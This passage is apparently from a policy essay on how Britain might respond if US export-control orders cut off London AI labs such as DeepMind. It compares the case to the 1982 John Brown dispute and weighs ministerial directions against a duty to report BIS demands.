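The United States could also retaliate against the London companies, as it did against John Brown. A denial order against DeepMind Technologies Limited could bar suppliers, including Google, from giving it American technology. John Brown could still build turbines under a narrow order, but an AI lab could do very little without American chips, code and cloud services. Google might respond as Apple did, by ending the part of its British business that caused the conflict. For a research lab, that would mean moving the work to California.

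Britain would also have fewer allies than in 1982, unless the American order affected labs in Paris and Zurich too. It would be starting a public dispute with the US government, whose tolerance AISI needs for early access to American models.

These objections make a direction a last resort, and the power to demand reports is more promising. BIS letters are confidential, so ministers might not learn that one had cut off a London lab. Once they had made a declaration about the American rules, they could require businesses in the UK to report any demand made under them. The exemption for what foreign companies do abroad covers directions but not this duty, so Google LLC could be fined in Britain for staying silent if it counts as carrying on business in the UK. Google might argue that American law forbade it to disclose the letter, and a British court would have to decide whether that was a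 reasonable excuse.
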